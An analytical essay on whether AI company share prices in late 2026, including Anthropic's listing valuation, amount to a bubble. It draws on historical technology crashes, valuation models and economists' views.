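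Many of them had bought the wrong part of the industry, though, by investing in holding companies. These owned shares in power companies, or in other holding companies, and borrowed at each level. With three levels, each half funded by debt, the shareholders at the top would own only $12.50 of every $100 of power stations. If the power stations lost 10% of their value, those shareholders would lose 80% of their money. Utility shares fell by nearly 90% between 1929 and 1932, and Middle West Utilities, one of the largest holding companies, failed in 1932.

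Radio was much newer. Americans spent about $60 million on radio equipment in 1922 and over $840 million in 1929. Investors could see that people wanted radios, but not whether the profit would come from selling sets, making broadcasting equipment or running stations. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) did all three. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, report that its shares cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Including dividends, someone who bought at the peak didn't break even until the 1960s, and by then RCA made most of its money from television.

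Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, concludes that innovation was an important cause of the rise in share prices in the 1920s. He studied how investors valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939, and found that they valued patents more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s and paid attention to patent quality. The 1929 crash did not significantly lower the value of patents relative to buildings and machines. *The Great Crash of 1929* also argues that the boom probably reflected real industrial progress, and attributes the crash partly to changes in public policy and the start of a recession.

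If that is right, investors in 1929 hadn't suddenly changed their minds about technology. Everything fell, including the shares of companies with good patents. For most of the 1930s, high-technology companies did no better for shareholders than low-technology ones, according to *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*. An AI share could likewise lose most of its value in a general slump even if AI kept improving as expected.

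### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

The first central power stations opened in 1882, but US factories did not see their big productivity gains until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners built several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and put machines where the shafts could reach them. Electrification then went through three stages:

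1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but work went on as before.
2. They gave each group of machines, and later each machine, its own motor. Workers could now switch off one machine without stopping the others.
3. They redesigned the factory. Without shafts, it could be a light, single-storey building, with machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them.

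Most of the gain came from the last stage, but owners had little reason to hurry because keeping a working factory was cheaper than building a new one. Few engineers or architects knew how to design the new kind of factory, either. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about half by 1920. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David estimated statistically that roughly half of that increase was linked to the spread of electric motors.

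A delay like this makes profits worth much less to shareholders. At Damodaran's cost of capital for Anthropic, $100 of profit earned 40 years from now is worth about $2.40 today.

David's account is the best historical support for the gradual-change view, and the productivity J-curve builds on the same idea. But part of the delay came from buildings that took decades to wear out. An insurance company can use AI without a new building, though it needs new procedures and people who know how to design them. That could still take years, but there is no obvious reason for it to take 40.

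### The internet and fibre networks

Forecasts of internet use made in 1999 and 2000 ranged from somewhat optimistic to absurd. In 1999 the research firm Forrester expected Americans to spend $184 billion online in 2004. They spent about $70 billion by the Census Bureau's count, which leaves out travel bookings, and about $140 billion by Forrester's broader count. Depending on the count, the forecast was 1.3 to 2.6 times actual spending, and online spending reached the predicted level two to seven years late.

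Traffic forecasts were much worse. In May 2000, Mike O'Dell of the telecoms company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days and would grow at least a millionfold in five years. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had calculated that it was doubling about once a year, which gives 32-fold growth over five years. Odlyzko estimated that US companies spent around $100 billion on long-distance fibre networks. Much of the fibre then lay unused, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

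O'Dell was wrong about current as well as future growth, and outsiders could have checked the current figure. Investors in AI labs depend on similar numbers, such as Anthropic's run rate, which nobody outside the company has verified.

Investors also lost money when they were roughly right about how much a technology would be used. The online toy shop eToys was once worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Its revenue in 1999 was $30 million. Toys "R" Us sold that much in a single day. eToys closed in March 2001, and parents went on to buy toys online from other companies.

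Even investors who picked companies that survived could wait years to recover their losses. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and 2001 and took until 2009 to recover. Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried internet traffic, roughly tripled its revenue between 2000 and 2025, but its share price didn't pass its 2000 peak until December 2025 because buyers in 2000 had paid for far more growth than that.

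Investors may also be slow to lower the share prices of companies hurt by a competitor's innovation. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche) uses over a million patents to compare share prices with later results. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified, while competitors' share prices barely moved even though their profits suffered. This resembles Damodaran's "big market delusion", in which investors price too many companies as winners.

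Use of the technology held up or grew in all four crashes:

| Crash | Fall in share prices | Use over roughly the same years |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1845–49 | 64% | Industry revenue up 43% |
| Electricity, 1929–32 | Nearly 90% (utilities) | Output down 14% |
| Radio, 1929–32 | 97% (RCA) | Homes with a radio up 80% |
| Internet, 2000–02 | 78% (Nasdaq index) | US traffic up roughly fourfold |

Rising use of AI therefore can't rule out a crash, and a crash wouldn't mean that AI had failed.

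### Why uncertainty can make a high price fair

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), Pástor and Veronesi argue that dot-com prices were not necessarily a mistake, because a company is worth more when investors are unsure how fast it will grow.

Suppose a company's value in $T$ years depends on its average growth rate $g$. Investors' best guess is $\bar g$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a bell-shaped spread around it. The expected value is then proportional to

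$$E\left[e^{gT}\right]=e^{\bar gT}\times e^{\sigma^2T^2/2}.$$

The first factor is what the company would be worth if it grew at exactly the expected rate. The second is the effect of uncertainty about that rate. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over 20 years, $\sigma T$ is 1, so the second factor is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The company is therefore worth about 65% more than if investors were certain it would grow at the expected rate.

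This happens because, with compounding, growing faster than expected adds more to a company's size than growing slower by the same amount takes away. Growing 5 points faster than expected for 20 years makes the company 2.7 times as large as expected, while growing 5 points slower makes it 0.37 times as large. The average of the two is about 1.5, and including larger, rarer deviations in growth raises it to 1.65.

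The argument makes Anthropic's listing price easier to defend, because the $920 billion of revenue it requires in 2036 only has to be the average of the possible outcomes. If the annual growth rate over the decade is uncertain by 10 percentage points, $\sigma T$ is again 1, and the middle outcome can be as low as $560 billion, which requires growth of 21% a year instead of 28%. Damodaran's range of $200 billion to $1.5 trillion implies less uncertainty. If revenue has a 90% chance of falling within that range, the average is only about 20% above the middle outcome.

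A price can be fair on average and still disappoint buyers most of the time, because a minority of very good outcomes raises the average. When $\sigma T$ is 1, there is a 69% chance that the company ends up smaller than the average across its possible outcomes.

An example from Pástor and Veronesi shows how much of a share's value can depend on the highest possible growth rates. The share costs 50 times next year's dividend, and the cost of capital is 20%. If investors know the growth rate, the dividend has to grow 18% a year forever to justify that price. If growth is instead equally likely to be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. But the top of that range is just below 20%, and the value given by the formula goes to infinity as growth approaches the cost of capital. About 60% of the share's value comes from the top percentage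 point of the range, where growth has a 7% chance of falling. No dividend grows at nearly 20% forever, so that part of the value isn't real.

Pástor and Veronesi use the example only to illustrate the idea. In their full model, competition gradually reduces a company's unusual profits, and the model still matches Nasdaq prices at the peak with a level of uncertainty they call high but plausible. Their best evidence is that the same level of uncertainty also predicts roughly how much Nasdaq shares moved from day to day. They claim only that the prices don't prove investors were irrational, not that investors were fully rational.

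If uncertainty supports today's share prices, they should fall relative to profits as that uncertainty declines. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) draws this conclusion for AI shares. Share prices could still rise if profits grew faster than the price-to-profit ratio fell.

### Whether success can push prices down

In a later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi argue that a technology's shares can fall because it succeeds:

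1. At first only a few small companies use the technology. If it fails, an investor with a hundred different shares hardly notices, so investors don't demand much extra return for that risk.
2. Good news about the technology raises expected profits, and its shares rise.
3. The same news makes it likelier that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A later disappointment would then hurt nearly every share at once, so owning many different shares no longer protects anyone.
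4. Investors demand a higher return for a risk they can't avoid, and that lowers the price.

The last step can have a large effect. If the cost of capital rises from 10% to 13%, the present value of a payment due in ten years falls by 24%, so expected profit has to rise by 31% to keep the price the same.

In hindsight, the rise and fall in prices would look like a bubble, but nobody could have predicted it because investors didn't know at the time which technologies would succeed. Pástor and Veronesi find support for this explanation in US railroads before 1861 and in the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq became about twice as sensitive to movements in the wider market, as their model predicts.

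Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code. They found that, with its standard settings, share prices crash only if the economy must either adopt the technology on one preset date or never adopt it. Near that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from never adopting to adopting now, so risk jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they choose, risk rises gradually, profits grow faster than the cost of capital does, and share prices never fall.

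Gutierrez and Ready also looked for share prices falling while profits rise, the pattern that would distinguish this explanation from others. Dot-com companies' profits fell sharply along with their share prices. From late 2022 to the end of 2025, AI companies' profits and share prices rose together. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested the same explanation on Britain's railways and found little evidence for it.

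China's AI shares fit better because they fell in 2026 while the companies' earnings were probably growing. But the reasons traders gave, such as high prices and tax bills, explain the fall without any change in how risky AI is for the whole economy. The criticism weakens the idea that success lowers a fair price much more than it weakens the idea that uncertainty raises it.

### Which technologies had bubbles

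Goldfarb and Kirsch started with a list of 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not their shares had boomed, because studying only famous bubbles would suggest that every new technology has one. They used old newspapers and share prices to find out what happened to each innovation, then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays.

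Radio had a clear boom and bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch found smaller ones in television and the telephone, and none in insulin, despite its dramatic medical benefits. Lasers and polyester didn't have one either.

Electric lighting produced a share bubble in London but not in Cleveland. When Charles Brush lit up a square in Cleveland in 1879, local businessmen who knew him funded his company, and there was hardly any market in its shares. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in companies using Brush's system and had up to two weeks to pay for them. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and their shares began to collapse that May.

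From such cases, Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

| Condition | Why it matters | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will profit and how | Many different stories can justify a high price | High: chipmakers, clouds, labs and customers all have a plausible claim |
| "Pure plays", companies that depend on one technology | Investors can bet on the technology directly | Growing: Anthropic has listed and OpenAI plans to |
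| A story that brings investors' beliefs together | People buy at the same time for the same reason | Strong: AI will soon do most office work |
| Inexperienced investors | They are likelier to believe the story | Likely, but hard to measure |

A Wired article applied the test to AI and gave it 8 out of 8, according to the summary in AllMind AI's *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*. The first three conditions clearly hold. The fourth is plausible, partly because people who use chatbots may feel they understand the business, as eToys' customers did. But high demand for AI shares doesn't show how many buyers are new to investing.

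Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a "bubble" only if many inexperienced investors were buying and a clear story was circulating, so two of their test's four conditions are partly true by definition. The link between the conditions and any large rise and fall in prices, whatever its cause, is more informative.

Definitions also affect how common bubbles seem. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* counts any rapid rise and later decline in share prices as a bubble, and finds bubbles in 73% of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. By that definition, investors should expect a boom and bust in AI shares. But neither study shows when the bust will come or whether it will take prices below today's level.

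### Boom, crash and wide use

The economist Carlota Perez describes a pattern common to these episodes in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting about 40 to 60 years. In the first half of each, investors rush to fund the new technology, build more than anyone can use profitably, and cause a crash. After the crash, governments and companies adapt their rules and habits, and the technology spreads through the economy. Her examples include the railway boom of the 1840s and the long period of growth that followed.

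On this view, a crash is a normal part of how a technology spreads, and society may gain even when investors lose. Britain kept its railways after 1849, for example, and internet companies got cheap fibre after 2002. Randall Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, goes further and suggests that stock markets may support prosperity because they encourage bubbles in innovation.

The pattern is too flexible to be much use as a forecast. There are only five cases, and the time between boom and recovery varies from a couple of years to more than a decade. Perez originally treated the crash of 2000 as the turning point for information technology, but after the financial crisis of 2008 she described the two as parts of one double bubble.

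Perez's theory can support opposite conclusions about AI share prices, because it is unclear whether AI starts a new technological revolution or continues an existing one. If AI starts a new one, the theory predicts a crash before wide use. Perez herself has argued that AI is part of the information revolution that began in 1971, in which case the main crash happened long ago and AI should be spreading through the economy now.

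### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 53% of US employees were using AI at work at least occasionally, and Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion. Such fast adoption makes a 40-year wait for profits unlikely, but it mainly means that investors will find out sooner whether they were right. Radio also spread fast, going from almost no American homes in 1922 to about 40% in 1930, and investors who bought RCA shares at the peak still lost nearly everything.

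AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner. Railway track and fibre lasted for decades, so a glut could last until demand caught up. Suppose an industry has built four times the capacity it needs and demand grows 50% a year. If nothing wears out, the glut lasts about three and a half years. If the equipment lasts six years, and owners retire a sixth of it each year without buying more, the glut lasts a little over two years.

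That helps companies that survive, because prices recover earlier, but it hurts whoever paid for the original equipment, since over a third of it will have been retired during the glut. It also leaves less for later buyers. A company that bought a bankrupt firm's fibre in 2002 could use it for decades, but one that buys used AI chips may get only a few years from them. The buildings and power connections will last longer.

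The largest difference is that AI may help to improve itself. AI is very probably speeding up AI research already, whereas better railways did little to speed up railway engineering. So earlier cases can't rule out much faster growth than any company has managed.

In Pástor and Veronesi's terms, self-improvement makes growth more uncertain, which supports a higher price. If Anthropic's growth over the next decade were uncertain by 15 points a year instead of 10, its median revenue for 2036 would have to be only about $300 billion, or growth of 14% a year, to justify the listing price. But half of the expected revenue would then come from a 7% chance that Anthropic takes in more than $2.8 trillion a year. An investor relying on that chance has to believe that AI could become productive enough to generate that much revenue and that rivals with similar models wouldn't compete the profit away.

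## Combining the evidence into a verdict, and why analysts differ

A share is worth the average of its values across possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is. So two people who imagine the same futures for Anthropic can still disagree about what its shares are worth if they assign those futures different probabilities.

### Weighting the scenarios

Damodaran's estimates of Anthropic's revenue in 2036 range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, with a central figure close to $1 trillion. With the margin, cost of capital and final multiple from the reverse valuation, each dollar of 2036 revenue is worth about $1.63 today. An investor multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

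| Revenue in 2036 | Value today | Hopeful weights | Cautious weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0.33 trillion | 30% | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $1.63 trillion | 50% | 40% |
| $1.5 trillion | $2.44 trillion | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted value | | $1.40 trillion | $1.06 trillion |

Both sets of weights are illustrative, since nobody can measure these probabilities. The cautious set gives the worst outcome 20 percentage points more probability than the hopeful set, and this modest change in beliefs lowers the value by a quarter. The listing price of $1.5 trillion looks about 7% too high with the hopeful weights and about 40% too high with the cautious ones.

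Neither set supports $2.1 trillion, the fully diluted price on 3 December. To justify that price, an investor who gave the worst outcome a 10% chance would have to give the best one about a 74% chance.

Doubts about profit matter as much as doubts about revenue. If competition held the margin to 15% in the middle scenario, that scenario would be worth $0.89 trillion, and the total under the hopeful weights would be $1.03 trillion.

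Market prices have recently moved by more than this. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 listing price in the first week (24/7 Wall St., *Why Jensen Huang's return at Nvidia spells trouble for Anthropic*, 2026), but by 3 December they were 43% above it. Nvidia's shares gained 31.5% on 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive 12 days after resigning (Kaul, *Jensen Huang, the Pied Piper of AI, is back*, 2026).

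### Whether prices require human-level AI

Some investors argue that a lab can justify its valuation without building AI that matches people at every job. They say it only has to become a very large technology company, and several of those already exist.

The argument has become harder to defend as valuations have risen. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion in October 2025 and $730 billion the following February. The table applies the reverse valuation's inputs to four prices. The last column removes ten years of inflation at 2.5%.

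| Date of the claim | Price | Revenue needed after ten years | Profit needed after ten years | Profit in money of that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI, $500 billion | $310 billion | $63 billion | $49 billion |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, $730 billion | $450 billion | $92 billion | $72 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, $1.5 trillion | $920 billion | $190 billion | $150 billion |
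| December 2026 | Anthropic, $2.1 trillion | $1.29 trillion | $266 billion | $208 billion |

Nvidia earned $184 billion over the past year, so the first three prices require less profit than an existing company makes. The December price requires about 13% more than Nvidia earned. The claim is therefore correct for a single lab at its listing price, although any other company is still unlikely to earn as much as Nvidia.

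The claim is weaker for the industry as a whole. Justifying the prices of Anthropic at listing, OpenAI and the AI half of SpaceX would together require about $1.6 trillion of revenue in today's money. That is roughly 60% of the current combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle, and much of it would have to come from money that companies now spend on staff.

Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics reached a similar conclusion from the cloud companies' spending, as Eastmoney reported in November. She calculates that their AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify that spending, or about 78% a year for four years. She thinks this is possible, but only if AI displaces existing companies and workers much faster than it does now. Today's prices are therefore justified only if AI can take over a large amount of paid work, though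 it need not be able to do every job.

Current AI valuations depend on continued progress, even if they don't depend on human-level AI. If AI stopped improving today, labs would save the cost of developing new models, but open-weight models would soon match their existing ones.

### Roubini, Bernstein, Krugman and Furman

Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, is among the most confident that prices are justified. In his December essay *The AI boom is not a bubble* (Roubini, 2026), he accepts that worries about circular financing and recent corporate scandals are valid but thinks people exaggerate the risk of a bubble.

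He had explained his optimism to Bloomberg in January. According to *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics*, he thinks AI could raise the US economy's sustainable growth rate from 1.8% to as much as 4% by the end of the decade. He also expects companies that succeed in building artificial general intelligence to grow as much as fivefold.

If US growth rose steadily to 4% by 2030 and stayed there, output in 2036 would be about $7 trillion a year higher than with 1.8% growth. Anthropic's required revenue would be 10% of that increase, a large but believable share. Roubini is mainly answering the second of the five questions, how much output follows from better AI. He is more optimistic about this than the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, who expect growth of only 3.3% to 3.5% even if AI progresses rapidly.

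On the first question, how fast AI will improve, Roubini relies partly on AI companies' own forecasts that general intelligence is three to five years away. He is a strategist at Hudson Bay Capital, a hedge fund that could gain or lose from the prices he comments on. In September he listed rising bond yields among his four main worries, according to 卜 in *末日博士”鲁比尼：AI并非泡沫，真正危险的是这四件事*. Higher yields could lower share prices even if he is right about AI.

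Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, expects AI to raise productivity significantly but still calls it "probably a bubble". He said so in a 12 November conversation with the economists Paul Krugman and Jason Furman, published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026). Bernstein's main concern is the fourth question, cost. He sees too wide a gap between what companies are spending and what they can plausibly earn, and he worries that they are increasingly borrowing to cover it.

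In *Updating our AI bubble call*, published in July, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) added a rough deadline to this view. They expect valuations to fall if AI stays unprofitable for another five to seven years, the period over which companies write off much of the equipment. AI shares rose roughly another 25% between their first bubble warning, in October 2025, and the update. They never claimed to know when prices would fall, but an investor who sold on the first warning would have missed that gain.

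Krugman's doubts are about the third question, who keeps the profit. He points out that the internet was as important as its promoters expected, but the companies that spent most on it captured little of the benefit. But he is "surprisingly uncertain" about AI because he doesn't see the public craze he remembers from the late 1990s, when bars showed business news instead of sport. Established companies are doing most of the investing this time, which is evidence against the presence of a crowd of inexperienced investors, one of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble.

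Furman, who chaired the same council under President Obama, also focuses on the third question. He thinks customers can switch labs too easily for any lab to dominate as Google did in search. He says a user who complains to Claude about high bills will get instructions for moving to ChatGPT. He also expects most people to be satisfied with older, cheaper models, much as most drivers don't need a racing car.

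He is reluctant to call AI a bubble, partly because he called Tesla one in April 2017 and its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. He also thinks that even a small chance of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" could justify its price.

The scenario table shows how small that chance can be. Suppose a fourth outcome gives Anthropic $10 trillion of revenue in 2036, which would make the company worth $16.3 trillion today. A 3% chance of that outcome raises the value under the cautious weights from $1.06 trillion to $1.5 trillion, the listing price. A 1% chance raises it only to $1.2 trillion. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% one, so the argument can support almost any price. Furman doesn't act on either side of the argument and keeps his savings in a global stock fund.

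### Grantham and Higgins

Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, sees a "slim to none" chance that the AI rally will end without a bust, The Next Web reported. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price at least two standard deviations above its long-term trend, a test that doesn't involve a forecast of AI. If prices varied around the trend in a bell curve, they would be that high only about 2% of the time.

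GMO has studied more than 300 such episodes. In large developed stock markets, including the United States in 1929, 1972 and 2000, prices always fell back to the trend. In a few other markets the trend changed, as it did for oil after 1970.

The test can't distinguish a bubble from a lasting rise in profits until years later. It flagged US shares at their peak in December 2021, and they fell in 2022 but recovered before falling to the trend. The S&P 500 is now about 50% higher than at the end of 2021. Grantham believes ChatGPT's arrival interrupted the crash. He may be right, but his rule still failed to predict the market for five years.

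Grantham agrees with Roubini that AI may change the world, and compares it to the railways. His test uses only past prices, so it doesn't show which of the five questions investors have answered wrongly. He also has an interest in the verdict, since GMO manages money for clients and his essay mentions his new book, *The Making of a Permabear*. Firms that sell ordinary share funds have the opposite interest. *Stock market correction?* (Ma, 2026) reports that after the November correction, one chief investment officer predicted the S&P 500 would rise 45% to 10,000.

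John Higgins's distinction between a bubble in share prices and one in earnings helps explain why common measures of value now conflict. In early November, the S&P 500 traded at about 19 times the next year's expected profit, roughly 20% below its peak ratio, and Nvidia's ratio was in the mid-teens, according to MarketWatch's *This is the biggest threat to the AI-powered bull market* (2026). Those ratios look ordinary, but the ratio of prices to average profit over ten years was still very high, according to Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026).

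Suppose an index costs $1,900, its companies earned an average of $50 a year over the past decade, and analysts expect them to earn $100 next year. The index costs 19 times expected profit but 38 times average profit. If profit is permanently higher, 19 is the more useful number. If profit falls back to $75, the index costs about 25 times profit and would have to fall by a quarter to return to 19 times profit.

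In March, Higgins told Rogelberg that the bubble in share prices had arguably burst already, but that there might be another "in the earnings themselves". He now expects the surge in profits to partly reverse in 2027. Analysts expect the S&P 500's profits to grow by 16.3% that year, and MarketWatch reports that five companies, four of them chipmakers, should supply 68% of the growth. If the five added nothing, growth would be about 5%.

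Higgins therefore disagrees with optimists mostly about the fourth question, because chipmakers' profits depend on how long other companies keep building data centres. In September, his "best guess" was that the bubble would start to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*. Capital Economics sells research instead of managing funds, so it has less to gain from prices moving in either direction. Unlike Grantham's test, Higgins's forecast can be checked soon, because it will be wrong if chipmakers' profits hold up through 2027 and 2028.

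### How AI could succeed without rewarding shareholders

All the scenarios so far assume that Anthropic's owners keep its after-tax profit. Governments, competitors or a disaster could prevent that even if the technology does everything its makers hope.

Regulation could delay Anthropic's future profit, and a two-year delay would lower its present value by 17% at Damodaran's cost of capital. In *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*, the market strategist Yardeni (2026) links the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections to voters' hostility towards data centres. Investors around the world sold AI shares two days later. Yardeni considers the backlash "a speed bump, not a roadblock". Limits on new data centres would hurt chipmakers most, while companies that already own data centres might be able to charge more.

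If the tax rate on Anthropic's profit rose from 25% to 40%, the company would be worth 20% less, so a value of $1.5 trillion would fall to $1.2 trillion. Governments would have most reason to raise taxes if AI replaced many workers, because they would collect less income tax and have more unemployed people to support.

That weakens Furman's argument about a small chance of an enormous payoff. If governments taxed profit at 80% in the scenario where Anthropic has $10 trillion of revenue, the company would be worth about $4.4 trillion instead of $16.3 trillion. Under the cautious weights, the chance needed to justify the listing price would rise from 3% to about 13%.

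Nationalisation would have a similar effect. A government that came to see frontier AI as a military technology might take over the labs and pay shareholders roughly the latest market price. Shareholders would then miss the very large later gains that help to justify that price.

An extreme catastrophe is different because it would destroy the value of everything else too. Edward Chancellor, a financial historian who wrote the second half of GMO's essay, repeats a market saying that investors should always sell insurance against asteroids, since nobody would be left to collect. By the same logic, someone who fears extinction has no financial reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to Anthropic's. But a smaller disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack that led governments to shut models down, would hurt AI shares far more than other shares.

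Competition is the most likely of these threats because it has already begun. Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that some corporate customers have capped their spending on the best models or switched part of their work to cheaper Chinese ones. Politics could add to the pressure. According to 24/7 Wall St., the columnist Parmy Olson argues that Huang, who supports open-weight models and has a good relationship with the White House, could steer the government towards policies that hurt Anthropic.

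### Signs that should change the estimate

Outsiders can observe the signs below, at least roughly, by the end of 2027. Each should change how an investor weights the scenarios.

| What to watch | Latest figure | Raise the estimate if | Lower the estimate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | It passes 70% by November 2027 | It is still below 50% by then |
| Gain in software releases as a share of the gain in commits | 17% | It passes 30% with newer tools | It stays at 17% or falls |
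| Anthropic's run rate in October 2027 | $81 billion in October 2026 | It is above $140 billion | It is below $103 billion |
| Compute as a share of Anthropic's revenue | 58% | It is below 45% for two quarters | It is above 60% for two quarters |
| Price of re-renting older AI chips | 95% of the original price in one case | It stays above 90% | It drops below 75% |
| Growth in S&P 500 profits in 2027 | 16.3% expected | It is 16% or more | It is below 5% |
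| Ten-year US government bond yield | 5.02% | It falls below 4% | It rises above 6% |
| New laws | Local limits on data centres | National law overrides local bans | A national halt on large data centres, or a tax rate on AI profits above 40% |

Most of these thresholds are judgements, but the ones for Anthropic's run rate follow from its listing price ($103 billion) and from investors' forecast for 2028 revenue (about $140 billion).

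A one-point rise in the cost of capital, applied over a ten-year wait, would lower Anthropic's value by about 9%. If buyers in 2036 also wanted the higher return, the final multiple would fall from 20 to about 17, and the total loss would be 24%. A change in bond yields can therefore change the valuation as much as the shift from hopeful to cautious weights, even without news about AI.

New share sales are harder to interpret. Owen Lamont, a fund manager at Acadian Asset Management, sees a 70% chance that US shares are already in an AI bubble, partly because companies have started selling shares instead of buying them back. *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that net sales reached $2.4 trillion in the year to 12 November. But Lamont counts SpaceX at its full market value of $2.2 trillion. Without SpaceX, the total is only $192 billion.

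Before Anthropic's listing, Lamont said he would be more confident that there is a bubble if it succeeded, or if smaller companies began listing at a rate of about five a week. Anthropic's listing has arguably succeeded. A wave of smaller listings at that rate would be a reasonable threshold for lowering the estimate, since weak companies find it easiest to sell shares when buyers have stopped being careful. A few large sales are less informative, because even Lamont isn't sure whether companies are selling because their shares are overpriced or because they need money for data centres.

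A fall in Anthropic's share price around May 2027 would be weak evidence that the company is worth less. Employees and early investors usually can't sell their shares for six months after a listing. If Anthropic's restrictions follow this pattern, many more shares could come onto the market around then, which could push the price down even if the company's expected profits haven't changed. Bernstein and Cummings cite research that links the end of such restrictions to the dot-com crash.
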